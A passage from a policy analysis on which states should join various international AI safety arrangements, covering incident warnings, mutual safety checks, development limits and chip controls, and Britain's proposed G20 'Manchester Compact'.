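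| Warn of incidents | Hosts of frontier developers to send warnings, all states to receive them (A) | The victim's identity and details an attacker could reuse (A) | Large: perhaps nobody else has noticed the danger (P) | Capability for senders, open membership for receivers (A) |
| Accept each other's safety checks | States whose developers sell in each other's markets (A) | Companies' confidential files (A) | Moderate: developers have to repeat the checks there (A) | Similar approach, judged by what the checks catch (P) |
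| Limit development | Every state able to exceed the limit (A) | Training methods and data centre security, even from inspectors (A) | Very large: the missing state can overtake the others (A) | Capability (P) |
| Withhold chips from violators | The main makers of chips and chipmaking equipment (E) | Intelligence about smuggling (A) | Large: a rival supplier can fill the gap (A) | Capability, meaning control of supply (P) |

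Eighteen of the 28 cells are supported only by argument. The last column lists precedents where a similar test worked reasonably well or seemed natural to the founders, such as limiting membership to the small group of countries that could export nuclear technology, but these precedents don't show that another test would have failed.

Sharing unfixed weaknesses fits none of the usual entry tests. The geopolitical test comes closest, but an ally with poor security should still fail.

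The coalition needs separate lists of the states that produce warnings and the states that receive them, because a state can make good use of a warning it couldn't have produced. A hospital in Malawi has to know which computers to disconnect, and its government can pass that message on even if the country has no AI developers. Senders can remove the technical details that would help an attacker and then warn everyone.

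The similar-approach criterion fits best where one regulator relies on another's work. If the EU accepted a South Korean safety check in place of its own, a weak check would put Europeans at risk. The United States and the EU already rely similarly on each other's inspections of drug factories. EU countries all apply the same EU rules, but the American regulator did not treat that as sufficient. It assessed each country's inspectors separately and did not finish until July 2019.

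China would belong on the lists for science, warnings and limits on development, and on some of the lists for test methods. It would not get details of unfixed weaknesses in American models, and its safety checks would rarely replace European ones because they cover different dangers. The United States would be on nearly every list, but without a federal AI law it would be an awkward partner for accepting safety checks.

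### What several lists would cost

Seven lists could produce seven bodies with overlapping work and different definitions of the same danger. A shared secretariat and a common set of terms would help. Exclusion can also spread from one body to another. Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied heavily on the network of safety institutes, China might feel excluded from the summits too. It could attend the summits, but a group it could not join would write the technical papers.

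Small governments would not have enough staff to attend every group. If seven groups each met four times a year, and each meeting took one official a week including preparation and travel, attending them all would take 28 weeks. That is more than half of one official's working year, in a ministry that may have only two people working on AI. Adan and colleagues suggest that regional institutes could represent several countries at once, and that a joint fund could pay for members with few resources to take part.

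Separate groups also make it harder to trade a concession on one task for a concession on another. Suppose the United States would gain 5 units and China would lose 3 if China restricted dangerous downloadable models. Suppose also that China would gain 6 and the United States would lose 4 if the United States sold China more chips. If different officials negotiate the two questions in different bodies, each country refuses the other's request because it would lose by agreeing. In a single negotiation they could agree to both, leaving the United States with a net gain of 1 unit and China with a net gain of 3.

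But when tasks are linked, a dispute over one can stop work on the others. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military talks. An AI coalition should negotiate limits and chips together but keep incident warnings separate, so that countries can still use the incident line if the other talks break down.

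Tiers may also become hard to change. The UN Security Council has had the same five permanent seats since 1945, and each holder can veto a change to them. Adan and colleagues would start by giving permanent places in the network's secretariat, probably to the United Kingdom and the United States. Velasco and colleagues want periodic reviews of their criteria, but members who stood to lose their seats would presumably conduct the reviews. It would be safer to let every seat expire after a few years unless its holder still met a published threshold.

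### Britain's plan for the G20

The British government is about to try a version of this problem. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. As the Prime Minister's Office explained in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

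1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but adds that Britain needs the United States and China to join. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate. The two recommendations are compatible if they concern different tasks. Middle powers can develop tests together, but a promise to keep AI under human control does little if the countries that build most frontier models have not made it.

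The G20 has roughly the right members for such a promise, although they came together to discuss the world economy. B.T. lists them in *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) as 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Twelve of the sixteen candidates for Velasco and colleagues' first track belong to the G20, and the Netherlands and Spain are represented through the EU. Only Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would depend on an invitation. The African Union's seat also gives African countries a say that they would not have had in the first track.

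A fixed list does not completely remove the host's influence, however. In November 2025 President Trump said that he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the 2026 summit in Miami. The G20 also works by consensus, so a state with no frontier developers can delay agreement on a text.

The main obstacle is American policy. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Later that month, all G20 members, including Britain, backed American-led principles along those lines. Burnham promised the UN that Britain would seek common standards through the G20, but *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) described those standards as rules that Trump rejects. American policy may be less settled than this suggests, since *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi,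 2026) reported divisions within the administration.

Past G20 texts are slightly encouraging. Turobov and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that they discussed AI governance without any language of competition, race or rivalry. But governments that must all agree on a text usually leave their quarrels out of it, so the absence of such language may reflect only diplomatic drafting.

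Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, although MPs are pressing for stronger oversight at home. A strict similar-approach coalition would probably exclude Britain because it lacks such a law. Waiting for others makes some sense if ministers fear that developers would leave, but it puts Britain in the slightly awkward position of asking other governments for commitments it has not yet put into law itself.

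In practice, the four guardrails would need different members. The American and Chinese governments could start with incident reports, since they have already agreed to set up a channel. Independent checks would be harder to share, because detailed evaluations are among the riskier forms of cooperation between rivals. Each country could instead appoint its own experts and publish the methods they use. The fourth guardrail would have to address downloadable models, and both China and the United States would have to make concessions on them.

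*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a report on a Politico story by the Greek news site Enikos, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and predicts that tight deadlines and internal disagreements will make consensus very difficult. If Washington refuses, Britain could still work with willing countries on testing and warnings. Burnham has already offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, and that offer does not depend on anyone signing an agreement. A smaller group could not deliver the first guardrail for the world, and calling its agreement global would hide the fact that it covers only some countries.

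Even an unsigned draft might be useful later. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), another Chatham House paper, argues that a crisis could make possible the global coordination that now seems almost impossible. Governments would then have little time to argue about which countries to include, so it would help to have settled the lists beforehand. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of its proposed standards before the Miami summit in mid-December. If the details specify which governments must report incidents, to whom and how fast, other countries can see which parts of the compact need them.
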